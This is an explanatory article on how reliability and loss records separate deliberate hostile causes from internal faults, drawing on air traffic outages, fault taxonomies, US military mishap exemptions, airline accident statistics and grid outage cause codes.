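# Separating adversarial from internal causes of system failure in reliability records

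## What it means to separate hostile from internal causes

Organisations that run aircraft, power grids, telephone networks or software services record each system failure and its cause. In all of these fields, it matters whether someone set out to harm the system or it failed by itself. Engineers need this information to know what to repair, and statisticians need it to work out how often each kind of failure happens. An attack and a breakdown can be hard to tell apart because they may look the same from the control room.

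On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, halted departures nationwide for more than four hours because radio and radar signals had become unreliable at 17 of its 22 regional centres. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and that its older equipment became unstable under the load. A denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a network with traffic so that ordinary messages cannot get through, looks the same. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, at first mistook its own outage of November 2025 for such an attack. The cause was an internal data file that had outgrown a limit in the company's software. Computer Weekly reported that staff were misled by the network's brief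 apparent recoveries early on and by the coincidental failure of the company's status page, which is hosted elsewhere.

IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reported that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the day after the ground stop that there was "zero evidence of anything nefarious", although nobody yet knew which equipment was at fault. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* describes the fuller account he gave Congress on 1 December. A technician tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. On 13 November he had trouble again and forced the installation through, unaware of a defect in the fibre-optic line, and a flood of messages spread from there across the network. Even this finding is preliminary, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation'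 of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

Whoever enters the event in a loss record, a file or database of such events and their causes, has to decide whether a deliberate act meant to harm the system caused the loss. The FAA could answer this before it could explain what had gone wrong. The same happened after the substation fire that cut power to Heathrow airport in March 2025. Within days the police had found nothing suspicious, but weeks later NESO's *National Energy System Operator publishes interim findings* (2025) still listed the root cause as unknown. An early report of "no evidence of an attack" means "no attack" only if investigators have looked where an attack would have left traces.

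### Loss, failure, error and fault

A loss is an event that destroys a system, or interrupts its service badly enough for someone to record it. To describe the causes of a loss, engineers still borrow terms that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) developed for computing systems in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. The paper defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

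A fault in this sense is an investigator's finding, and another investigator with different evidence may reach a different one. The cause code, the category of cause that a loss record assigns to an entry, is just as uncertain, even when it looks like a plain fact.

*Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) gives an example of how a fault, an error and a failure relate. An AND gate is a circuit that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Suppose a defect grounds one input, so the gate always reads it as 0. For three of the four input pairs, the output is still correct and the fault is dormant. When both inputs should be 1, the gate outputs 0, which is an error. A failure follows only if the wrong 0 affects what the whole system does.

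Faults also form chains, since the failure of one component is a fault for the next one that relies on it. In Bedford's account, a defective line kept the router from configuring itself, the router's messages flooded a backup line, and the regional centres received unsteady data. The cause an investigator names depends partly on where she stops tracing the chain.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that terms such as "fault" and "error" lack consistent meanings across standards. It follows a 2017 international standard in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, whereas Avižienis and colleagues define an error as the effect of a fault. Anyone comparing two loss records has to check which definitions each one uses.

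### Malice, intent and the system boundary

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints: when the fault arose, whether it arose inside or outside the system boundary, whether nature or people caused it, whether it affects hardware or software, its objective, its intent, whether it came from accident or incompetence, and how long it lasts. Each viewpoint has two values, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. Many are meaningless, because a natural fault such as a lightning strike has no objective, for example, and they keep 31.

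The viewpoint closest to the question of hostility is the objective. A fault is malicious if someone introduced it in order to harm the system. Intent is a separate viewpoint. A fault is deliberate if the person meant to do what he did, even if he meant no harm. In Bedford's description, the technician in Arkansas chose to push the installation through, so the fault was deliberate but nonmalicious, a bad decision rather than a slip of the hand. Avižienis and colleagues apply the intent viewpoint only to nonmalicious faults, because malicious faults are deliberate by definition.

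Investigators sometimes know that someone caused a failure deliberately but not why. A malfunction at a substation in Linz, Austria, briefly cut off power to as many as 20,000 households. Police concluded that an unknown person had caused it intentionally, but krone.at's *Vandalism Causes a Power Outage* left open whether it was a prank or sabotage. A careful record-keeper could not yet record the outage as hostile.

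The third axis, whether a cause is inside or outside the system, depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes tests of AI agents that call outside programs through a tool server. It treats a server failure as an external fault because it draws the boundary around the agent. For the company that operates the server, the same failure is internal.

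Objective and boundary cross, as these examples show:

| | Inside the system boundary | Outside the system boundary |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | A logic bomb that a developer hides in the code | An intruder's exploit; an administrator who abuses his access |
| **Not malicious** | A worn part; a software bug | A solar flare; an operator's wrong setting |

Some causes of failure are neither hostile nor internal, and some are both. A solar flare or a storm comes from outside, and nobody intended it. A saboteur on the staff is hostile and works inside the organisation. Avižienis and colleagues would classify his actions by where the fault originates relative to the system, not the organisation. If he plants a logic bomb during development, the fault is internal, and if he exceeds his rights on a running system, it is external.

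A hostile, or adversarial, cause is a deliberate act meant to harm or subvert the system, whoever commits it. An internal cause is a fault in the system's design, material, software, data or operation that nobody introduced to do harm. This definition is wider than the "internal fault" of the 2004 paper, because it includes mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. Storms and accidental cable cuts by diggers fit neither definition. If a record offers only two codes, the person filling it in has to put such events under one of them, which distorts that code's count.

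Hostile and internal causes overlap more awkwardly when an attack exploits an internal fault. Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. In one passage they say an external fault can cause an error only if a vulnerability is already present; in a later one they say external faults "usually" need one. If a vulnerability is always necessary, every successful attack from outside is a mixed loss that required both a hostile act and an internal fault, and record-keepers need a rule for assigning it to one cause or the other.

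A vulnerability is a form of latent weakness, an internal fault that does no harm until an attack or an unusual condition activates it. Such faults can stay dormant for a long time. Microsoft traced its worldwide outage of 12 November 2026 to a defect that had entered its gateway software in July and stayed unnoticed until traffic conditions exposed it, IBTimes UK reported. The fault at the Heathrow substation was present for longer. The final review found that moisture in a bushing, the insulated fitting that carries a conductor into a transformer, had most likely caused the fire. *Moisture in substation bushing caused Heathrow outage* (Evison, 2025) notes that samples had given an elevated moisture reading as early as 2018. Bedford also described "a dormant vulnerability" in the design of the FAA's network, which routine work activated but an intruder who knew of it might also have used.

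### Why the split matters

The most practical reason to separate the two is that their remedies differ. *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that after the ground stop the FAA suspended further installations of the new routers, the contractor L3Harris asked the manufacturer for a software change, and the transportation secretary told Congress that his department must watch its contractors more closely. Supervising contractors does little against a foreign intelligence service, which calls for access controls, surveillance and police work. Rahmanan (2026), in *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up*, observes that after an attack people ask how the enemy got past the defences, while after a maintenance accident they ask what the defences could have prevented at all. The contrast is a little too sharp, since repairing a latent weakness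 protects against both. But the remedies can also conflict, and anyone who counts both kinds of loss together cannot see that trade-off. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, describes AI models that find flaws in code faster than companies can safely fix them, so that fixing them raises the risk of accidental outages.

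Unlike wear, an attacker also adapts. Europe's transmission grid follows the N-1 criterion, which requires it to withstand the failure of any single line, transformer or generating unit. If two lines each fail independently and are out of order for one hour in a thousand, both will be down together for one hour in a million. But a saboteur who knows that the grid can spare either line but not both will cut both on the same night, and the one-in-a-million figure can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

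On 1 September 2026, five generating units with a combined 4.2 gigawatts dropped off the grid in the Rhineland, hours after attackers had damaged power lines in eastern Germany. Consumers in the Rhineland kept their supply. Police treated the Rhineland case as a deliberate act but had not established a link between the two. Herbert Saurugg, a blackout expert, told The Insider for *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* that an attacker would have to disable several critical components at once, in different regions, to overwhelm the grid's reserves. Breakdowns can also disable several components together when they share a cause. But unlike corrosion, an attacker may well move to another target when engineers reinforce the first, which makes past hostile losses a poorer basis for forecasts than past breakdowns.

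Whether a cause was hostile or internal also affects who is responsible for a failure and who pays for it. A warranty may cover a defective part but not one that a saboteur broke, and many insurance policies exclude acts of war. Even when the parties agree that there was no attack, they can dispute which internal fault was to blame. The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026) reports that Bedford pointed to the router's installation, L3Harris pointed to an incompatibility between two types of router, and a spokesperson for the manufacturer said of its routers, "They did not fail." Each had something at stake in the answer, and officials were asking Congress at the time for $50 billion to modernise the system.

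A finding of hostile cause can also put a person on trial. In July 2020 a fire destroyed the USS Bonhomme Richard, a $1.2 billion assault ship, during an overhaul in San Diego. A federal investigator ruled out accidental ignition (USNI News, *Government Defense to Make Closing Arguments in Bonhomme Richard Arson Case*, 2022), and the Navy charged a young sailor with arson. Defence experts replied that nobody could rule out the damaged lithium-ion batteries or a forklift found in the area (Los Angeles Times, *Sailor acquitted of arson in San Diego Navy ship fire*, 2022). A military judge acquitted the sailor, who by then had spent 55 days in custody, ProPublica reported. The acquittal did not establish that the fire was an accident, so someone who relied on the trial alone would have to record the cause as masked, meaning that investigators can narrow it only to a set of candidates or cannot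 narrow it at all.

### From single losses to rates

Record-keepers must decide what counts as a loss before they can turn such events into figures. The FAA stressed that the ground stop was not a complete outage, because some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. A list of total outages would therefore omit it, while a list of nationwide ground stops would include it but omit a similar router problem in November 2009 that never led to a nationwide halt. The threshold has to be the same for hostile and internal causes. If a record includes every minor act of vandalism but only major breakdowns, hostile losses will seem more common than they are.

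The next step is to assign each loss a cause code, then set a rule for losses that are hard to code because their causes are mixed or masked. Deleting the unsolved cases biases the result if attacks are harder to prove than breakdowns.

The last step is to divide by exposure, the amount of use over which the losses occurred. Depending on the system, that may be flight hours, sorties or sessions with an AI model. A rate is the number of losses divided by the exposure. Take an invented company that flies delivery drones:

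| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hours | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Losses from internal causes | 4 | 5 |
| Losses from hostile causes | 2 | 7 |
| Internal losses per 10,000 hours | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Hostile losses per 10,000 hours | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Both kinds of loss increased in number, but the rate of internal losses halved, so the drones became more reliable. The rate of hostile losses rose by 40 per cent. A manager who saw only the combined rate, which fell from 3.0 to 2.4 per 10,000 hours, would miss that increase.

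Total flight hours may be the wrong measure of exposure for hostile losses, though, because a drone can be attacked only when it is within an attacker's reach. If the company flew 2,000 hours over dangerous districts in the first year and 10,000 in the second, and all the attacks happened there, the hostile rate per 10,000 dangerous hours fell from 10 to 7. The drones had become safer in those districts, and hostile losses rose from 2 to 7 because the company sent them there more often.

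If a thirteenth drone vanished in the second year and nobody found the wreck, the cause could be internal or hostile. The internal rate per 10,000 flight hours would then lie between 1.0 and 1.2, and the hostile rate between 1.4 and 1.6. Each kind of loss also removes drones that might later have been lost to the other kind. For example, a drone that an attacker brings down in March can no longer wear out in June. Statisticians call this situation competing risks.

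## How military aircraft records divide combat losses from accidents

The US armed forces use written rules to distinguish aircraft lost to enemies from those lost to accidents. The most important rules are in the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), an instruction that applies to every service and that the department last amended in June 2019. No other edition seems to have replaced it by May 2026, when *DODI 6055.07*, an entry on Semper Admin Portal, a reference site for Marines, still listed the 2011 text.

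The instruction defines a mishap as, roughly, an unplanned event that damages property or harms people. Its glossary does not define a combat loss. Safety offices therefore start with everything that has gone wrong and exclude what the enemy caused. Historians and engineers in the services have listed combat losses using other definitions, so the same aircraft can be a combat loss in one list and an accident in another.

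### The mishap procedure

The procedure has nine steps. An official first asks whether an event caused death, injury, illness or property damage and, if so, whether someone intended that outcome. An intended outcome, such as the destruction of a drone by a missile on a test range, is not a mishap. A deliberate act with an unintended outcome can still be one, so a military equivalent of the FAA technician's forced router installation would count as a mishap.

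The instruction does not specify whose intention matters. If an enemy gunner's intention to bring an aircraft down counted, this rule would already exclude every shoot-down, and the department would not need the next exemption, for enemy action. So the department probably means its own side's intentions. But the U.S. Navy's *Naval Aviation Safety Program* (2024), the manual that applies the instruction to naval aircraft, uses the culprit's intentions to classify crimes. It keeps criminal negligence in the mishap system because the damage "was not the intended outcome".

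In the second step, the official goes through a table of 21 exemptions. One covers damage or injury "by direct action of an enemy", including manoeuvres in response to hostile fire, a hostile force or "a perceived hostile threat". It applies even if the enemy hits nothing and, on a plain reading, even if the threat is not real. Another exemption covers vandalism, riots, sabotage, terrorism and crimes such as arson. The fire on the USS Bonhomme Richard falls under this exemption if an arsonist lit it, but counts as a mishap if a battery started it. The procedure has no separate outcome for a fire whose cause remains masked.

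Some internal failures are left out too, because the department also exempts the replacement of parts that wear out normally, as long as the damage stays within the part. The remaining events also include some mishaps that are neither hostile nor internal. Under the Navy's manual, for example, it is a mishap when a bird flies into an engine and damages it.

In the other seven steps, officials assign the mishap a category and a severity class, notify their superiors, investigate, write reports and pass on the lessons. Class A, the most severe, includes any mishap that kills someone or destroys a crewed aircraft. The instruction requires no further action on an exempt event after step two. The investigation is step seven, so an official can remove a loss from the mishap system before anyone has formally established its cause.

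The services can revise a loss's initial classification. A U.S. Air Force investigator who concludes that an exemption applies requests deletion of the record and uploads supporting documents. The service's safety centre reviews the request if the mishap belongs to one of the two most severe classes. The Navy's manual instead requires units to report losses to direct enemy action in its safety database, though not as mishaps, and the admiral who heads the Naval Safety Command makes the final decision on exemptions. The Navy's method gives researchers a better chance of recovering the exempt losses later. Under the department's instruction, safety investigators who discover that a crime contributed to a mishap must also suspend their work and notify criminal investigators.

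### Friendly fire

The exemption for enemy action does not cover suspected friendly fire, in which forces mistakenly or accidentally hit their own side while fighting an enemy or shooting at what they believe is an enemy. These cases stay in the mishap system, and the Department of Defense requires both a safety investigation and a legal investigation.

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18F fighters returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship cruise missiles. It fired at both and destroyed one, whose crew ejected safely. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The cruiser's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was defective, and its crew had trained too little with the carrier's air wing. The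 Naval Safety Command counted the loss as a mishap.

The Gettysburg's crew fired deliberately to destroy the target, but nobody meant to harm an American aircraft, so the loss had no hostile cause. Whether the cause was internal depends on whether the analyst draws the system boundary around the F/A-18F alone or around the whole strike group, including its faulty equipment. The department's rule uses the wider boundary. This makes sense for a safety programme because the Navy can repair its identification equipment and train its crews, but cannot control an enemy's missiles.

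It takes little evidence to exempt a loss from the mishap system or to keep it in. A loss is exempt if the crew merely perceived a threat, unless friendly fire is suspected.

### What counts as a combat loss

*A Comparative Analysis of USAF Fixed-Wing Aircraft Losses in Southeast Asia Combat* (Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory, 1977) uses a much narrower definition. Richard Gabbert and Gary Streets studied losses between 1962 and 1973. They counted an aircraft as a combat loss only if the Air Force lost it because all or part of an enemy munition struck it or its crew on a combat mission. An aircraft that flew into a hillside while its pilot was dodging a missile would not count.

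The definition suited Gabbert and Streets' purpose, which was to find out which damaged systems had brought aircraft down and whether protecting the fuel tanks had helped. Aircraft that no munition had hit offered no evidence on either question. The delay between the hit and the loss did not affect the classification. Gabbert and Streets sorted losses by how far each aircraft flew after being hit, and they still counted those that came down more than 50 nautical miles away as combat losses.

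The study applies this definition only from its third section onwards. The second section uses the official list of the Air Force command post, which contained over 1,600 combat losses. A total from the second section and a breakdown by type of damage from the third may therefore describe sets of aircraft selected under different rules.

The Air Force Historical Research Agency used a broader definition in *USAF Manned Aircraft Combat Losses 1990-2002*. It lists 17 aircraft, 14 from operations against Iraq and three from the former Yugoslavia. Surface-to-air missiles destroyed 13 of them and anti-aircraft guns three. The remaining aircraft, an EF-111A radar jammer, crashed on the night of 13 February 1991. Its crew believed that an enemy fighter was attacking them and manoeuvred so wildly that they lost control. According to the agency, there was no attack.

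The agency nevertheless listed the aircraft under "Direct enemy action-other" in its table of causes, but called the event a "maneuver accident" in another table of the same paper. Both descriptions are defensible, since the crew would not have flown that way outside a war, but no enemy did anything to their aircraft.

Gabbert and Streets would have excluded the EF-111A because no munition struck it. The current mishap instruction, which the department issued twenty years after the crash, would exempt it as enemy action because the crew perceived a hostile threat. Yet the only cause was internal, a mistake in operating the aircraft.

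Classifying the EF-111A crash as an accident instead of a combat loss makes little difference to the overall loss rate. The Air Force flew more than 29,300 combat sorties in the 1991 war against Iraq and lost 14 aircraft, or 0.48 per 1,000 sorties. Without the EF-111A, the rate is 0.44. But the change reduces the number of combat losses for that aircraft type from one to none. The crash was better evidence that crews needed a more reliable way to tell whether an enemy fighter was there, but a planner who read only the code might conclude that the EF-111 needed better protection from fighters.

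A count of combat losses can also exclude losses that an enemy caused. Retired general David Deptula told the Washington Examiner for *Air Force's 'NASCAR pit crews' forced into overdrive by Iran war* that the United States had lost only two crewed combat aircraft in combat operations over Iran during the 2026 war. He listed attacks on parked aircraft separately, alongside friendly fire and a mid-air collision. His count is a reasonable way to judge how well crews and aircraft fared in Iranian airspace, but it leaves out the enemy attacks on parked aircraft.

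### Aircraft that disappear

These definitions all depend on someone knowing what happened. The Navy once had a more explicit way to record that nobody knew, though it still required a guess. When it removed an aircraft from its inventory, it gave the loss a four-character code. According to *Pre-March 1965 Classification-Loss Codes*, a list on a website about the A-4 Skyhawk, the characters recorded the reason for the removal, what the aircraft was doing, the cause of the loss, and what became of the aircraft.

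The list of causes has two headings, "enemy action" and "not enemy action", and "missing; cause unknown" appears under both. If a pilot leaves on an attack mission and never returns, the clerk can record the loss as 1SV2 (enemy action) or 1SE2 (not enemy action). The clerk would presumably choose 1SV2 if the aircraft had vanished over hostile territory, but the list gives no criterion.

The two codes record a masked cause together with an opinion about it, which can be useful as long as nobody later mistakes the opinion for a finding. Suppose a squadron lost ten aircraft to enemy ordnance and six in known accidents, and four more went missing, three recorded under code V and one under code E. An analyst who follows the headings will conclude that the enemy destroyed 13 of the 20. If she treats the causes of all four missing aircraft as unknown, she can say only that the enemy destroyed between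 ten and 14. The range better reflects what is known, and she can calculate it only because the Navy gave separate codes to missing aircraft.

The old codes also define enemy action differently from the modern exemption. They include sabotage, which the current instruction exempts separately. They also include landing crashes caused by enemy damage to the runway, which Gabbert and Streets would have left out. But none of them covers an aircraft that is damaged or lost while its crew, or the ship carrying it, tries to avoid an attack.

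### The aircraft that fell from the USS Harry S. Truman

On 28 April 2025, as a ballistic missile approached the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, sailors in the hangar were moving an F/A-18E that was blocking a door they needed to close. Task & Purpose reports that the ship turned without an announcement and sped up to 30 knots. As the ship leaned, the unsecured aircraft rolled backwards and pulled a small tractor with it. The sailor at the aircraft's brakes and the tractor driver got out just before the aircraft and tractor went over the side.

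The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. SeaWaves, a naval news site, reports that the primary cause was a failure of the aircraft's brake system, and that poor communication between the bridge and the crews on the flight deck and in the hangar contributed. The investigators did not blame the turn, because they found that it was not excessive and that the ship had leaned further on other occasions. They concluded that the aircraft would probably have stayed tied to the deck with proper communication.

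The Naval Safety Command nevertheless counted the aircraft as a combat loss and left it out of its mishap statistics. Its spokesperson, Sarah Langdon, said in Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* that the loss was exempt from safety and mishap reporting altogether because the ship was evading an incoming missile. But the Navy's manual still requires the unit to report a loss to enemy action, even though it does not count as a mishap.

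This was a mixed loss. The ship made that turn at that moment because of the missile, but the aircraft would probably have stayed aboard if its brakes had worked. Dividing such a loss between its causes is a separate problem, and the exemption settles it by attributing the whole loss to the enemy. If the Truman had made the same turn in an exercise, the loss would have been a Class A mishap.

Eight days later the Truman lost another aircraft, an F/A-18F, when the arresting wire meant to stop it on landing failed. The crew ejected before the aircraft went into the sea. Sailors had reassembled the arresting gear incorrectly that morning, and investigators found that the pace of combat operations, a shortage of staff and fatigue had contributed. By keeping the ship at war for months, the enemy had again made an internal fault more likely to cause a loss. But no missile was approaching as the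 aircraft landed, and the Navy counted the loss as a mishap.

The table shows how four tests classify three of the aircraft. Only the mishap entries for the two naval aircraft record decisions the Navy made. The other entries come from applying each test to the facts.

| | EF-111A, February 1991 | F/A-18F that the Gettysburg shot down, December 2024 | F/A-18E that fell from the Truman, April 2025 |
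|---|---|---|---|
| Mishap instruction of 2011 | Exempt as enemy action | Mishap, friendly fire | Exempt as enemy action |
| Vietnam analysis of 1977 | Not a combat loss | Not a combat loss | Not a combat loss |
| Old Navy strike codes | Not enemy action | Not enemy action | Not enemy action, towing accident |
| Deliberate act meant to harm US forces | None | None | Missile attack |

The instruction exempts both the F/A-18E and the EF-111A, though the two losses have little in common. When the F/A-18E was lost, a real missile was heading for the Truman, but the aircraft's brakes also failed. The EF-111A's crew feared a fighter that did not exist. A researcher who found both under "enemy action" and counted them as hostile losses would be only partly right about the F/A-18E and wrong about the EF-111A.

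### Seven losses out of 75

The definition of a combat loss matters more when most of a force's wartime aircraft losses have other causes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force had lost 75 aircraft since 11 September 2001 while supporting operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. Direct contact with the enemy caused seven of those losses, or 9 per cent. The magazine dated the count 30 June without giving the year, which was probably 2009.

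An earlier count by Air & Space Forces Magazine listed 65 losses, including the same seven to the enemy. The later count of 75 added nine Predator drones and an F-16 that crashed on take-off after its engine failed. Of the 75 aircraft, 48 were Predators and 24 were crewed. The enemy accounted for four of the Predators and three of the crewed aircraft.

The Air Force's chief of staff, General Michael Moseley, gave a very different impression a little over five years after the 2001 attacks. He said the service had lost 83 crewed aircraft since then, 18 of them "in combat", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That is six times the number lost through direct contact with the enemy in a later count, which listed three when it should have listed at least as many as he did. He probably meant aircraft that crashed on wartime operations for any reason, of which the earlier of the two counts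 listed 23 with crews.

Enemy fire caused seven of the 75 losses, contrary to the common assumption that it causes most aircraft losses in war. An air force that had prepared its aircraft only against enemy fire would not have addressed the causes of the other 68. Without exposure figures, these counts cannot be converted to loss rates.

The way a loss is labeled can also determine which budget pays for the replacement. During the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, Congress financed much of the fighting through supplementary budgets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aircraft Losses Mount* quotes an Air Force colonel who called training accidents a fiscal "gray area". The crews were not flying combat sorties, but they were often preparing to deploy to a war, which could justify a replacement from the war budget. An official seeking that money has a reason to describe an accident as war-related,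 whatever its cause code in the safety database. The loss lists a service compiles for budget requests may therefore be broader than those it compiles to prevent accidents.

### Faults that appear only under threat

The first advantage of the exemption for enemy action is speed. The Truman's officers knew at once that their ship was evading a missile, but the public did not learn about the brakes until more than seven months later. Record keepers can classify a loss by its circumstances on the day it happens. To classify it by primary cause, they have to wait for the investigation and may have to revise the classification as the findings change.

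The rule is also consistent. Two officials who agree that a ship was manoeuvring to avoid a missile will both exempt the loss, even if they disagree about whether the brakes or the missile mattered more. Excluding losses during an attack also partly prevents the mishap rate from rising merely because an enemy fires more often. Accidents caused by the strain of war still count, however, as the failure of the arresting wire shows. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Task & Purpose that the Truman group's high tempo had contributed to the increase in major naval aviation mishaps, from eight in the 2024 fiscal year to 14 in 2025.

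Some internal faults become visible in those minutes. A weak brake can hold an aircraft on a level deck for years, and its weakness may show only in a sharp turn at 30 knots. Suppose that ten aircraft roll off carriers because of the same defect, nine while the ships are evading missiles and one during an exercise. The mishap statistics will include only one of these losses. An engineer who relies on them will see a rare accident, although the defect has destroyed ten aircraft and could destroy more when ships come under attack.

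Exempting a loss can also change what witnesses tell investigators. The Department of Defense lets safety investigators promise confidentiality to witnesses of aviation mishaps, so that a sailor can admit a mistake without supplying evidence against himself. Legal investigators collect evidence for lawsuits, disciplinary action and public release, and the safety privilege does not protect what a witness tells them. If an exempt loss receives only a legal investigation, a sailor who forgot to pass on a warning has less reason to admit it.

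A service can still learn from an exempt loss. The Navy investigated the Truman case and changed its procedures, and crews now keep aircraft tied down during evasive turns. Its manual also encourages units to file a hazard or incident report when an exempt event calls for corrective action. But these reports don't add to the mishap count, so an engineer who wants to know how often brakes fail has to search them and the combat losses as well as the mishap records.

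## How civil aviation, power and telecoms records code malicious acts

The US military exempts losses to enemy action from its mishap count. Civil record-keepers must also decide how to treat malicious acts. Aircraft manufacturers leave hostile acts out of their accident statistics, while power and telecoms records include them under separate cause codes. A newer European law requires companies to report a suspicion of malice within a day and the cause later.

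### What an accident rate leaves out

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers commercial jets heavier than 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes), except those built in China, the Soviet Union or its successor states. It does not count events that result from "a hostile action, including sabotage, hijacking, terrorism and military action" as accidents. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) has a similar rule that also lists suicide.

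The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, defines an accident more broadly than Boeing does. ICAO counts it as an accident if an aircraft suffers serious structural damage or disappears between boarding and disembarkation. Its definition excludes injuries that people inflict on themselves or others, but not missile damage to an aircraft. Boeing excludes hostile action and lists this as one of its departures from ICAO's wording.

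Boeing counted 36 accidents in 33.1 million departures in 2025, or about 1.1 per million. The count excludes malicious acts such as bombings, which are not evidence about aircraft design or pilot training, so the rate is useful for comparing aircraft types or judging whether training has improved. But it does not give a passenger's chance of being in a crash, because malicious acts also cause crashes.

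The omission makes a large difference in some regions. Iranian forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 in January 2020, killing 176 people, and 38 died when Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 crashed in December 2024 after Russian missiles exploded near it. Boeing assigns accidents to the region where the airline has its headquarters, which for both airlines is Europe and the North Atlantic. It reports only 21 deaths on board for that region between 2016 and 2025, so it cannot have included either flight. Including both would raise the total to 235, more than eleven times as high. The rate of fatal accidents would increase much less, from 0.11 to about 0.14 per million departures, because the number of events would rise only from eight to ten.

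### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

Flight 8243, from Baku to Grozny in southern Russia, crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. Russia's aviation regulator first suggested a bird strike. Within days Azerbaijan's president said fire from Russian territory had hit the aircraft by mistake, and in October 2025 President Putin acknowledged that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded close to it.

Kazakhstan investigated the crash of flight 8243 under the ICAO rules for accidents, but the organisations that publish accident statistics treated it differently. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts seven fatal accidents with 244 deaths on board in 2024. Two crashes, one in South Korea and one in Brazil, account for 241 of those deaths, so the total cannot include the 38 people killed on flight 8243. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, includes deliberate acts and counts 16 fatal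 accidents and 333 deaths. Deliberate acts are unlikely to explain all nine extra accidents, so the two lists probably also differ in which aircraft and flights they cover.

An accident database can also include hostile acts while keeping them separate from breakdowns. ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of officials and industry leaders, sponsor a shared list of occurrence categories. The list has a "security related" category for criminal or security acts that lead to accidents or incidents, such as hijacking, sabotage, suicide and acts of war. The CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team acknowledges that some organisations do not regard these events as accidents, but it categorises them to help prevent more. Analysts can use the category to calculate the accident rate with or without hostile acts. Boeing's summary omits those flights, so its readers have to find them elsewhere.

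The taxonomy also allows several categories for one event, so a bombing that starts a fire on board can be coded under both security and fire. Boeing's chart of fatal accidents puts each accident in a single principal category, which CAST assigns separately.

The labels "military action" and "security related" can cover events in which no one meant to harm an airliner. If Azerbaijan's president was right, the missile crew fired deliberately but did not know the aircraft was civilian. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg made the same kind of mistake when it shot down an American fighter. A count of attacks on civil aviation that includes these entries will therefore include some errors of identification.

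Deliberate interference with aviation also has its own reporting system. ICAO's *Incident Reporting Guidance and Taxonomy* explains that Annex 17, ICAO's rules on aviation security, requires each state's security programme to define how companies report such acts to the authorities. The accident rules are in Annex 13, so a researcher may have to consult two sets of records, with different categories, to find everything officials know about one flight.

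### Crashes that nobody has explained

Boeing also leaves out crashes that ICAO's reviewers have coded "unknown or undetermined". The most important recent example is Air India flight 171, which crashed after taking off from Ahmedabad in June 2025 and killed 241 of the 242 people on board. Boeing reports 67 deaths on board for 2025, and including this flight would raise the figure to 308. If investigators find an accidental cause, Boeing can add the flight in a later edition, but if they find a deliberate act, Boeing's exclusion of hostile action will keep it out permanently. Until then, readers can say only that between 67 and 308 people died on board in accidents involving the jets Boeing covers.

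EgyptAir flight 804 crashed into the Mediterranean in May 2016 with 66 people on board, and the crash was coded as unknown for years. Egyptian investigators suspected explosives, while French investigators suspected a cockpit fire. ICAO's Occurrence Validation Study Group, which reviews the categories, recently changed the code to fire, and Boeing added the flight to the 2026 edition of its accident statistics. This raised Boeing's 2016–2025 count of onboard deaths for Middle Eastern airlines from 62 to 128.

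According to ICAO, the study group has members from about 17 states, about eight international organisations and about eight major manufacturers, including Boeing and Airbus. The manufacturers know their aircraft well, but they have a stake in whether the group codes a crash as a bombing, a fire or a component failure.

Boeing says that it leaves out unknown causes in line with the industry's efforts to identify the most dangerous kinds of accident. An unexplained crash is of little help in choosing between better runway markings and better fire detectors. But it is still a loss, and leaving it out makes the newest figures the least complete. Boeing defines a hull loss as an aircraft destroyed or beyond repair, including one that has disappeared, yet its summary leaves out an aircraft coded as missing until investigators determine what happened.

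### Power lines: two codes out of 18

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which enforces standards for the high-voltage grid, records hostile acts together with breakdowns. When a transmission line or transformer trips automatically, the company that owns it chooses a cause from a list of 18. One of these used to be "vandalism, terrorism or malicious acts". For outages since 2024, NERC has renamed this code "physical security incident" and added another for cyber attacks. Researchers can continue the old series past 2023 by adding the counts for the two codes.

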